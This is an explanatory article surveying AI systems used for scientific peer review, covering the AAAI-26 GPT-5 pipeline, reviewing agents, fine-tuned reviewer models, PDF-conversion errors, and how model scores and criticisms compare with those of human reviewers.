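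A paper entered that system as a PDF. The software first resampled its images to 250 dots per inch, so that large figures would not fill the model's context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at once. Another model, olmOCR, then converted the PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables with ordinary characters. It wrote the equations as LaTeX, the code in which most computer scientists typeset mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 received both versions of the paper, with instructions on how to use them together, and worked through five stages:

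| Stage | What GPT-5 examined | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the contribution, and whether the evidence supports them | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics, statistics and reproducibility | Python |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
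| Significance | Related published work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search |

Each stage received the results of the earlier ones, so a misunderstanding in the story stage could affect the later ones. In the significance stage, GPT-5 had to ignore preprints and use only work published at leading venues. This protected authors from complaints about unreviewed papers, but it may also have made some papers look more original than they were, because much new machine learning research appears first as preprints. The search mattered because GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, almost a year before AAAI-26 began reviewing.

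GPT-5 then merged its findings into a draft with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references. In the self-critique stage, it checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations. A final stage revised the review based on this critique.

In the last step, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, checked the quality of the reviews. It looked for reviews that named the authors, used offensive or biased language, or lacked a required part, and for signs that the paper broke the conference's rules. The team read every flagged review and found several papers that revealed their authors' identities. Because o4-mini did not see the papers, it could not tell whether a criticism was true. GPT-5 checked its own criticisms during the self-critique, using the same converted text.

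Invented references were rare. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

The team ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the results before processing the rest. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $23,000. OpenAI donated the computing credits and agreed not to retain the papers. The team has kept the exact prompts secret to make it harder for authors to write papers that exploit them.

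Narrow questions seem to help even without tools. In a test with planted errors, the story stage caught 67% of the flaws in its own area, while a single general prompt caught 35%. However, merging the findings into finished reviews dropped some flaws that the significance stage had caught.

### An agent with files, code and a search engine

An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, instead of following a fixed sequence for every paper. In December 2025 Kim, Yoon and colleagues set up three such agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked from a folder of the paper's files. About three quarters of the 82 papers came with code, in one case 8,285 files. The agents had a command line, a file editor, a to-do list and web search, and could take up to 5,000 steps.

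All three models received the same prompt. The agent had to read everything, list possible criticisms, run the code where feasible, search for relevant literature and then recheck each criticism before writing. It could raise at most five criticisms, in order of importance, or none if it found no significant problem. For each one, it had to state a claim, support it with quotations from the paper, the code or other publications, and explain why each quotation revealed a problem. The prompt also listed six review criteria from *Nature*, with the validity of the work first.

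One criticism of a paper on simulating molecules shows what the tools add. The agent quoted the sentence describing the central calculation and found the matching line in the submitted code. It reported that the calculation failed with an error on a certain kind of input, and cited the software library's documentation, which includes a warning about this failure. A model with only the manuscript could have suspected the weakness but not tested it.

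The limit of five criticisms kept the agents to their strongest points. They averaged 4.2, against 8.8 for the human reviewers, who had no limit. But when the team later let GPT-5.4 raise up to fifteen, it raised about twice as many as before and covered 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms instead of 27%, with no loss of accuracy by the team's automated measure.

The papers, and often their reviews, were already public, so the team removed *Nature*, Springer and Research Square pages from the search results. This filter could not remove anything already in the models' training data, and some of the papers dated from 2020.

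An agent that reads many files soon collects more text than fits in its context window. The software then has the model summarise the older material, which loses details. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame this for a common complaint from their expert judges, that the agent reported something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, faulted a study of future air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper included the correction and an equation for it. Lost context is a plausible cause, but a model can also overlook a passage it still has in full.

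*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) addresses the memory problem with a structured log. At each step, its agent sees only the passage it has just opened, the paper's table of contents and the log. The agent logs the paper's claims, its own questions and other notes, then chooses which section, table or equation to read next. Each claim starts as "to be verified" and can later become supported, weak or invalid. Every strength and weakness in the review must cite entries in the log, and the software rejects any that do not.

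The log lets a person trace a criticism to its origin. Two human reviewers checked 120 strengths and weaknesses this way. The cited entries supported 98% of them, but only 87% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Most mistakes therefore arose while the agent was reading, before it made any judgement. ProReviewer also sometimes noted an error in a paper in its log but left it out of the review, a fault it shares with AAAI's system.

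### Several reviewers and a merged report

Developers can also run several AI reviewers on a paper and combine their reports, much as an area chair does. Some give each copy of a model a different persona or role. Others use models from different companies, in the hope that they will miss different problems.

Several automated reviewers find more problems than one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that one agent raised 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms and the three agents together raised 46%, though experts complained that the agents often repeated one another. When the reviews are merged, keeping only the points that several models raise should remove some false alarms, but it also discards anything that just one model noticed. Keeping everything produces a long review that somebody has to sort.

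Assigning roles to models may improve reviews less than organising the questions well. Fang and colleagues ran four designs on the same model, Qwen3.5, and had other models grade the reviews from 0 to 1. AgentReview and AI-Scientist-v2, which they class as multi-agent systems, averaged 0.44 and 0.45. TreeReview, which breaks a review into a branching set of questions, averaged 0.55, and ProReviewer averaged 0.60. Fang and colleagues developed ProReviewer themselves, so its lead is weak evidence.

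### Models trained on human reviews

In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on examples of one task, in this case papers paired with their reviews. Most of the examples come from ICLR because it publishes its reviews. Idahl and Ahmadi trained OpenReviewer this way in 2024. Later models trained this way include DeepReviewer (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, *DeepReview*, 2025) and TrustReviewer (Ho, Liu and colleagues, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, 2026). *ReviewGuard* (2026) and ProReviewer add a second phase of training with rewards.

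| System | Size of model (parameters) | Training material | Later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer, 2024 | 8 billion | 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS | None |
| DeepReviewer, 2025 | 14 billion | 13,378 ICLR papers with reviews and author replies | None |
| ReviewGuard, 2026 | 7 billion | 16,861 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and other venues | Later citations |
| ProReviewer, 2026 | 8 billion | ICLR 2025 papers, with reviewing steps written by a larger model | Valid format, depth, use of evidence, and a score close to the human average |
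| TrustReviewer, 2026 | 8 billion | 112,743 pairs of ICLR papers and reviews | None |

These models are all small, so anyone with modest hardware can run them privately. That suits venues that forbid uploads, but the models start with far less general ability than GPT-5.

Idahl and Ahmadi collected 141,000 reviews to train an automated reviewer and kept those from reviewers who said they were at least fairly confident. They paired each review with the earliest available version of the paper, because authors revise in response to reviews. A model trained on the final versions would learn to criticize faults that had already been fixed.

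Fine-tuning cured the generosity of the general models. OpenReviewer's average rating was 5.4, the same as the human reviewers'. But a model can match the average without telling good papers from bad ones, and the reward in ProReviewer's second phase shows how little closeness to human scores may demand. If $\hat{s}$ is the model's score and $\bar{s}$ the human average, the reward on a scale from 1 to 10 is

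$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - \bar{s}|}{9}\right)$$

A model that is off by one point scores 0.89 on this measure. Human ratings in Idahl and Ahmadi's test set had a standard deviation of 1.2, so a program that gave every paper 5.4 would be off by about one point on average and would also score about 0.89. ProReviewer scored 0.88. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ, but a high score clearly does not prove good judgement.

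A model trained on reviews also picks up whatever else they contain, including reviewers' personal opinions. Training on thousands of reviewers should average out one person's quirks, but not a prejudice that many share, such as the distaste for unsurprising results that ARR warns against. Filtering reviews by reviewer confidence does not help much, because a confident reviewer can be wrong and nobody checked whether the criticisms in the training data were correct.

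Zhu and colleagues wanted DeepReviewer to imitate a reviewer's reasoning, but published reviews rarely spell that out, so they had Qwen and Gemini models reconstruct what a reviewer might have thought. The models compared each paper with earlier work, drew suggestions from the reviews and the authors' replies, and checked each criticism against the paper. A Qwen model also screened the finished training examples for consistency and completeness.

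*ReviewGuard* rewards the model for agreement with a paper's later citations, so that its training doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. This is attractive because reviewers' scores tracked citations poorly among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. But citations also reflect fashionable topics and famous authors, and a model rewarded for predicting them could learn to favour both.

Recent training data may also include reviews written with AI, so Ho and colleagues call their examples "official" reviews rather than human ones. To measure the effect of training on such reviews, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four more models on 2024 reviews, of which the first model had written 0%, 33%, 66% or 100%.

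Training on machine-written reviews made the successor models more lenient and their reviews more alike. The successor trained only on official reviews was already too lenient, giving a 5 or 6 to 55% of the papers that official reviewers had rated 3. The one trained only on machine-written reviews did so for 69%. Much of the change appeared with only a third of the training data machine-written, when the share of all papers that received a 3 fell from 20% to 9%. Different reviews of the same paper also became about 11% more similar by the team's measure of meaning, which may partly reflect style. The experiment used one family of small models, so larger models might behave differently.

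Ho and colleagues tried to repair the damage without retraining the model, by shifting its internal values towards those that official reviews produce. The model's ratings became slightly more varied, but its reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

Training seems to improve the scores a model gives more than its criticism. Fang and colleagues used ProReviewer's method on the untrained 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and its reviews averaged 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the trained 8-billion-parameter version. The small model's scores were closer to human scores (0.88 against 0.72), but the large model supported its criticism better. The small model still needed training, and scored 0.13 without it.

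### Errors from converting the PDF

A PDF records where characters are on the page, but often not which column a number belongs to or which symbols form a fraction. Conversion software has to infer this structure, and its mistakes affect every design described here.

Tables are often damaged when a paper is converted to Markdown. In the audit of ProReviewer, one of the two main kinds of error was reading a number from the wrong row or column, and 60% of these misreadings came from tables with stacked or merged headings. Markdown tables normally have a single heading row, so they have no standard way to show a heading that spans several columns. A reviewer that reads the wrong column may then wrongly report that a paper contradicts its own results.

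Automated reviewers can also misread equations. In early tests for AAAI-26, GPT-5 misread notation and tables when it had only the PDF, so the team added the Markdown version. Some authors and reviewers still reported misreadings afterwards. A lost minus sign can make a correct proof look wrong. A converter that predicts plausible text might also correct a mistake in the paper, which is harder to notice because the reviewer would never see the mistake.

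Kim, Yoon and colleagues told their agents that the text might contain conversion errors and that they should not fault a paper for these alone. This should prevent some false alarms, but an agent could also dismiss a real mistake in a formula as a conversion error.

Only some AI reviewers receive a paper's figures. AAAI's system and the agents of Kim, Yoon and colleagues were given images, but ProReviewer works from text alone, so it cannot check whether a curve supports the paper's description of it.

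Developers also shorten papers to fit the model's input limit. OpenReviewer and TrustReviewer discard appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details, and ReviewGuard keeps only the beginning of a long paper. Such a reviewer may report that a proof is missing when the software removed it. During training, if a human reviewer criticised something in an appendix, the model is trained on the criticism without the passage that prompted it, and may learn to make claims it cannot verify.

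Some conversion problems are easy to fix. OpenReviewer displays the converted text so that authors can correct it before requesting a review, and the AAAI team converted a few unusual PDFs by hand. Zhu and colleagues avoided much of the conversion by using the LaTeX source where authors had posted it. A conference could ask for the source with every submission, which would preserve the equations and tables, though the model would still need to read the figures as images.

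## Agreement with human scores and decisions

The score is the easiest part of an AI review to check. ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings and its decisions, so researchers can run a model on thousands of papers and compare the scores without asking an expert to read anything. Results range from no agreement to about as much as human reviewers have with each other. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, and much of it from the choice of measure.

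### Three measures

Suppose a model gives paper $i$ the score $m_i$, and the paper's human reviewers gave it an average of $h_i$. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical distance between the two, with large gaps weighing more than small ones:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Lower is better. Correlation ignores the distance and measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the human ones:

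$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the average model and human scores over all papers. A value of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Some studies report Spearman's version, which applies the same formula to the papers' ranks.

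The third measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), compares scores with decisions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. With $A$ accepted papers and $R$ rejected ones,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{AR}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\left(\mathbf{1}[m_a > m_b] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[m_a = m_b]\right)$$

where $a$ runs over the accepted papers, $b$ over the rejected ones, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect separation gives 1.

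Take five papers, of which the conference accepts the last two:

| | A | B | C | D | E | RMSE | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | | |
| Model that always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.41 | None | 0.5 |
| Model that is three points too generous | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The constant model has a much lower RMSE than the generous model, but a program chair should still prefer the generous one. Subtracting three points from its scores reproduces the human scores exactly, whereas the constant model gives every paper the same score and so can't rank them.

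Squaring the RMSE and expanding it explains why this happens:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = (\bar m - \bar h)^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2r\sigma_m\sigma_h$$

The first term measures how generous or harsh the model is overall. The $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the model's and the humans' scores, and only the last term depends on whether the model can tell papers apart. A model with the right average has its lowest possible RMSE, $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$, when the standard deviation of its scores is $\sigma_m = r\sigma_h$. With a correlation of 0.5, this RMSE is only 13% lower than that of giving every paper the human average. RMSE therefore favors models whose scores stay close to the average, and it barely reflects a moderate ability to rank papers.

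### Guidelines in the prompt

Many developers paste a venue's reviewer guidelines into the prompt. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested whether this brings a model's scores closer to human ones. They drew 1,500 submissions at random from ICLR 2024, removed the references and appendices, and compared each model's rating with the average of the paper's human ratings. They used three open-weight models from 2025, which anyone can download and run. Closed models such as GPT-5 would have cost more and made the results harder to reproduce.

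The baseline prompt told the model it was an expert reviewer and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with a short justification. The other prompts added the reviewer guidelines of ARR, NeurIPS or ICLR, either as published or as ChatGPT had rewritten them into bulleted instructions. The RMSEs were:

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
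| ARR, as published | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| NeurIPS, as published | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| ICLR, as published | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |

Guidelines reduced the error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although Li and colleagues conclude that they did so for every model. Both exceptions involve Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose RMSE rose from 3.06 to 3.18 with ARR's published text and to 3.08 with the rewritten NeurIPS text. ARR's published text was also the least useful of the three guideline texts for every model. This may be because much of it warns reviewers against bad grounds for criticism, which a model that is already too generous does not need, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

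The published NeurIPS text helped most, but rewriting it wiped out its advantage, even though the rewritten version was supposed to keep the same criteria. The criteria themselves therefore probably did not cause the improvement. In one review written under the published text, Qwen3-30B-A3B marked a paper down against numbered checklist questions about code, error bars, a limitations section and societal impact. The paper was an ICLR submission, which did not have to follow a NeurIPS checklist, and some of the missing details may have been in the appendix, which the team had cut off. The model gave the paper a 6, but gave it an 8 under a different set of guidelines. The published text may have helped by making a generous model find fault with every paper, which would lower its RMSE whether or not the faults were real.

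The baseline, a prompt without guidelines, also has a flaw. Only the prompts with guidelines explained the scale (10 for a strong accept, 5 for borderline, 1 for a strong reject), so some of the improvement may come from that one-line explanation.

Li and colleagues also generated guidelines from human reviews. They graded ICLR 2024 reviews on length, timeliness, use of references and consistency. They then gave 30 reviews from the top, middle or bottom of the range to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a checklist of what reviewers praise and criticise. These checklists mostly did worse than the official guidelines. The quality of the source reviews made little difference. For two of the three models, the checklist from the worst reviews gave a slightly lower RMSE than the one from the best.

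In a final variant, the model had to compute its score from the checklist. It earned a point for each of ten good qualities the paper had and lost one for each of ten bad ones. The total $t$, between −10 and 10, then became a rating:

$$\text{rating} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{t + 10}{20}\times 9 + 1\right)$$

This rubric scoring raised the RMSE in every comparison, for example from 3.48 to 4.57 for Qwen3-32B with the checklist from the best reviews. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to let models score holistically, but I think the formula is the likelier problem. A paper with eight of the good qualities and two of the bad ones gets an 8, and it is easy to answer yes to a question such as whether the problem is "significant and timely". A rubric like this could rank papers well and still have a very high RMSE, as the generous model does in the example above. The experiment also tested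 rubrics only with the generated checklists, so it isn't evidence against a rubric built from official guidelines.

If the human averages for the ICLR 2024 papers were spread like those in Idahl and Ahmadi's test set (mean 5.4, standard deviation 1.2), giving every paper a 5.4 would produce an RMSE of about 1.2, and giving every paper an 8 would produce about 2.9. The best RMSE in the table, 2.07, is worse than that of always guessing 5.4, and most of the others are no better than that of always guessing 8. The standard deviation would have to exceed two points for any of these models to beat always guessing the mean.

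This also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' explanation that, without guidelines, the model often defaulted to the dataset's mean score as a safe choice. Their plots do show its ratings bunched around one value, but ratings bunched around the human mean would give an RMSE near 1.2, not 3.06. The ratings must have bunched somewhere else, most likely well above the human mean.

### Inflated scores

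The most common fault in models' scores is that they are too high. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, ran nine open-weight models on the full text of papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and a few smaller venues, mostly from 2017 to 2023. The models' average ratings ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, and their RMSEs from 2.59 (gpt-oss-120b) to 3.69 (Llama-3.3-70B). The models usually rated their confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10, however large their errors, so a venue could not use stated confidence to pick out the reliable scores.

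Akella and colleagues found that the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, and by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 or higher. They interpreted this as decent judgement of strong papers and poor judgement of weak ones. However, the small errors on strong papers are not evidence that the models recognised them, because a program that always answered 8 would also be within a point on nearly all the strong papers and at least five points off on the weak ones.

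A high average score is easy to correct. In a follow-up test, Akella and colleagues told two models that most papers should score between 4 and 7 and that only 5% deserve an 8 or more, and let them reason for longer. RMSE fell from 2.34 to 1.55 for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.09 to 2.23 for Qwen3-Next-80B. The team still found no improvement in alignment with human judgement, as one would expect if the instruction mostly shrank the first term of the formula.

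Telling AI reviewers in general terms to apply high standards is a less reliable way to bring their scores close to human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that had been told "only the best of the best papers get accepted." On 60 papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3.

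Some newer models score papers lower than human reviewers do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models rated papers higher than the humans did. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, scoring on average 1.50 points above the humans on ICLR 2023 papers and 2.43 above them on NeurIPS 2022 papers. But GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored about half a point below the humans on both sets of ICLR papers, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored below them at all three conferences.

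The models' use of the upper end of the scale varied even more. These are the shares of the same ICLR 2025 papers, about three quarters of which the conference had accepted, that seven of the models rated 8 or higher:

| Model | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% |

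A conference that treated a score of 8 as a clear accept would accept nearly every paper if it used one of these models and none if it used another. Any threshold has to be set separately for each model, and reset whenever the company updates the model.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models systematically overrate weak submissions. Score inflation causes part of this, but a model with no overall bias would do it too. If its ratings stay close to the average and don't follow the human scores perfectly, it will rate the weakest papers too high and the strongest too low.

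### Acceptance rates

A model can also accept the right number of papers but choose the wrong ones. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, published the full results of the experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers under ACL's instructions. The human reviewers had accepted about 67% of the papers, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98%. o3 and GPT-5 accepted close to the same share as the human reviewers, but Verma and Landrum report very poor accuracy for all six models.

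A realistic acceptance rate is weak evidence of judgement. A program that accepted 67% of the papers at random would match the human decision on only about 56% of them ($0.67^2 + 0.33^2$), fewer than the 67% it would match by accepting everything.

Verma and Landrum gave the models a psychological questionnaire about values to look for the cause of this "yes-bias". The answers from all six emphasised concern for others and openness to change, and played down self-interest and conservation (security, tradition and conformity). They suggest that these values clash with those of peer review. However, o3 and GPT-5 had the same broad profile without approving nearly everything, so the profile cannot be the whole explanation.

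### Narrow scales

A venue can correct inflated scores by subtracting a constant, but it is much harder to repair scores that don't separate good papers from excellent ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested whether models make this distinction on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks ("orals"), a format given to about 4% of accepted papers. They matched the three groups by topic, removed any mention of the decision from the PDFs, switched off web search and chose models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted. Each model reviewed each paper once.

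| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. The human scores clearly separated orals from posters, but none of the models' scores did. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about as strictly as the humans did, but scored orals too low. Gemini scored too high throughout and gave 16 rejected papers an 8, while the other two models gave no rejected paper that score. The test statistics in the paper do not fit its stated sample sizes, so I trust the direction of these differences more than their exact strength.

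The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. The ICLR form allowed only the ratings 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and no model ever used 0 or 10, so ties were common. The human score was an average over several reviewers, which can fall between those ratings and smooths out individual opinions. The organisers also saw the human ratings when they picked the orals. Averaging several runs, or letting the models use decimals, might reveal distinctions that a single coarse rating hides. But a venue that asked a model to fill in the standard form would get the coarse rating.

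### Correlation with human scores

Two studies report a correlation of 0.15 between models and human reviewers, but they measured quite different things, so the second does not confirm the first.

The 0.15 that Akella and colleagues report is the best result among five open-weight models given only the title, abstract and keywords of 26,391 papers. Gemma-3-27B and Nemotron-Super-49B both reached it, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.01. Low figures are unsurprising here because an abstract seldom shows whether the experiments are sound. The models' scores remained weakly related to the human ones when the team gave them the full text.

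Baumann and colleagues gave their two models the papers as PDFs and compared each model's score with the scores of individual human reviewers. They also measured how well the humans agreed with one another:

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, all of ICLR 2026 | 0.18 |
| Two human reviewers, 60-paper sample | 0.14 |
| Either model and a human reviewer | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer | 0.26 |
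| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human reviewer | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

Two human reviewers' scores also correlated at only about 0.15, and GPT-5.1 did better than that. The sample is small, and the result for Claude is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Baumann and colleagues also used ratings given before the authors replied, and reviewers' ratings tend to converge afterwards. Still, the low correlation is mostly due to disagreement in ICLR's first-round scores rather than to the models.

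Noise in the human scores caps this correlation, as it did for the NeurIPS committees. If reviewers' private opinions are independent and two reviewers correlate at $\rho$, a perfect judge would correlate with the average of $k$ reviewers at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For $\rho = 0.18$ this gives a maximum correlation of 0.42 with a single reviewer and 0.68 with an average of four. GPT-5.1's 0.26 is therefore about three fifths of the single-reviewer maximum. Correlations with single reviewers are not comparable to correlations with averages, because the same model's correlation will be higher with averages.

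Other studies that used average human scores found much higher correlations, though not for every model. On 50 ICLR papers, Fichtl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for one of their three models and −0.01 for another. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company Sakana AI that reads a paper in several passes before writing a review. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.61 to 0.67 on ICLR 2025 papers, similar to the 0.59 between the two human committees at NeurIPS in 2021.

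Correlation also depends on how much the papers vary in quality. A sample with many very good and very bad papers gives a higher correlation than a sample of borderline ones, even if the model judges both equally well. Teo and colleagues found lower correlations when they looked at accepted and rejected papers separately. Some drop is inevitable because each group covers a narrower range, but conferences mostly need help with papers near the acceptance threshold.

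GPT-5.1 and Claude, models from different companies, agreed with each other far more (a correlation of 0.49) than either did with people. They may both have picked up real quality that noisy human scores obscure, or they may share preferences that have nothing to do with quality. Correlations among scores cannot separate these explanations.

### Predicting acceptance

Decisions are a harder test than scores because they reflect the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's judgement, but they also depend heavily on the reviewers' scores. At ICLR 2019, all 43 papers with an average score of at least 7.5 were accepted, and 204 of the 205 papers with an average of 4 or less were rejected. Ranking ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021 by their average score predicts the decisions with an AUC of about 0.955, according to *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026). This is a practical upper limit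 for a model that predicts decisions from the paper alone.

Baumann and colleagues calculated AUCs for ICLR 2026 from reviews submitted to the conference. They used an AI-text detector's labels to separate reviews written entirely by a model from all others, which they counted as human although some had AI help.

| Papers | Number | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
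| At least two of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The first row is the paper's headline comparison, and it overstates the gap. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and most reviews were human, so the typical paper in that row had one AI score compared with an average of two or three human scores, which is less noisy. The second row is closer to a fair comparison, and there the difference shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047, though the confidence intervals still do not overlap.

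Area chairs saw all of these scores before they decided. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, the AI scores would predict decisions less well for that reason alone. In the last column, human and AI scores together predicted decisions better than human scores alone, but this doesn't prove that the AI scores added information about the papers, because the chairs were using both sets of scores. Reviewers who pasted in a model's text may still have chosen the rating themselves.

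*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because no area chair saw its model scores. It sampled 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and used only models whose knowledge ended before 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.71, which means it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about seven times in ten. That is accurate enough to help flag papers for another look, but far too weak to decide which papers get in. On a separate measure of score alignment, Claude's scores agreed with those of human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835), while the scores from GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) agreed slightly less. These are among the most recent models tested in this way.

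### What agreement leaves out

All of these measures treat the human score as correct, but about half of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores in 2014 came from individual opinion. The measures can therefore penalize a model for a correct judgment. Suppose three reviewers give a paper an 8 because none of them checked the main proof, and a model finds that the proof fails and gives the paper a 3. The model's review is the most valuable of the four, but the model's RMSE, correlation and probably AUC get worse. Human reviewers missed errors like this in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

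Two reviewers can both give a paper a 4 for different reasons, one because the evaluation data leaked into the training set and the other because the paper compares too few methods. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models complained more often than humans about missing comparisons with other methods, and less often about computing costs. In the 12-model study, Li and colleagues found that the share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for human reviewers. GPT-5.4's average rating was still among the closest to the human average at ICLR.

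Human and model reviewers can instead both be judged against a later outcome. Akella and colleagues compared their scores with papers' citation counts after five years. The correlation with citations was 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for those of gpt-oss-120b. That model was also better than the humans at identifying papers that reached the top 1% of their field by citations, with an AUC of 0.600 compared with 0.573, but Qwen3-Next-80B was worse than the humans, at 0.526.

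These differences are small and open to a serious objection. The papers date from 2017 to 2023 and the models came out later, so their training data could include years of discussion of the papers that had become famous. The human reviewers had no such knowledge. gpt-oss-120b also gave lower scores to papers that displaced earlier work instead of building on it (a correlation of −0.21, against −0.09 for the humans). If that pattern is real, a model that predicts citations better than people do could also be harder on unconventional research. A fair test would have models score papers before anyone has read them and then wait several years, but the models would be long out of date by then.

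## Blind comparisons of human and AI reviews

Agreement on scores is a poor measure of a review's quality, so several teams have had judges compare human and AI reviews of the same papers. The results depend on how well the judges know the paper's field, whether they can tell which reviews a model wrote, and whether they are people or language models.

### What 45 scientists thought of 2,960 criticisms

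The most detailed comparison, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, appeared in May 2026. They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty, to rate reviews of papers from their own subfields. The 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, covered the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, the team collected up to three human reviews from the journal's first round and added reviews by its three agents. It then split every review into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of these items.

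The scientists first judged whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated, counting any slight doubt as a no. If they judged that it was, they rated the point as significant (2), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0). If they rated it 1 or 2, they then judged whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. A correct, significant criticism with enough evidence counted as "fully positive". After rating the criticisms, each scientist picked the best and the worst human review of the paper.

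| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers made the fewest mistakes. The scientists marked 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as incorrect or unclear, compared with 7.7% of the best human reviewers' criticisms. GPT-5.2 still scored highest on the combined measure because its correct criticisms were more often about something important. Claude and Gemini also scored higher than the best human reviewers, but their leads were small and could be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the worst human reviewers.

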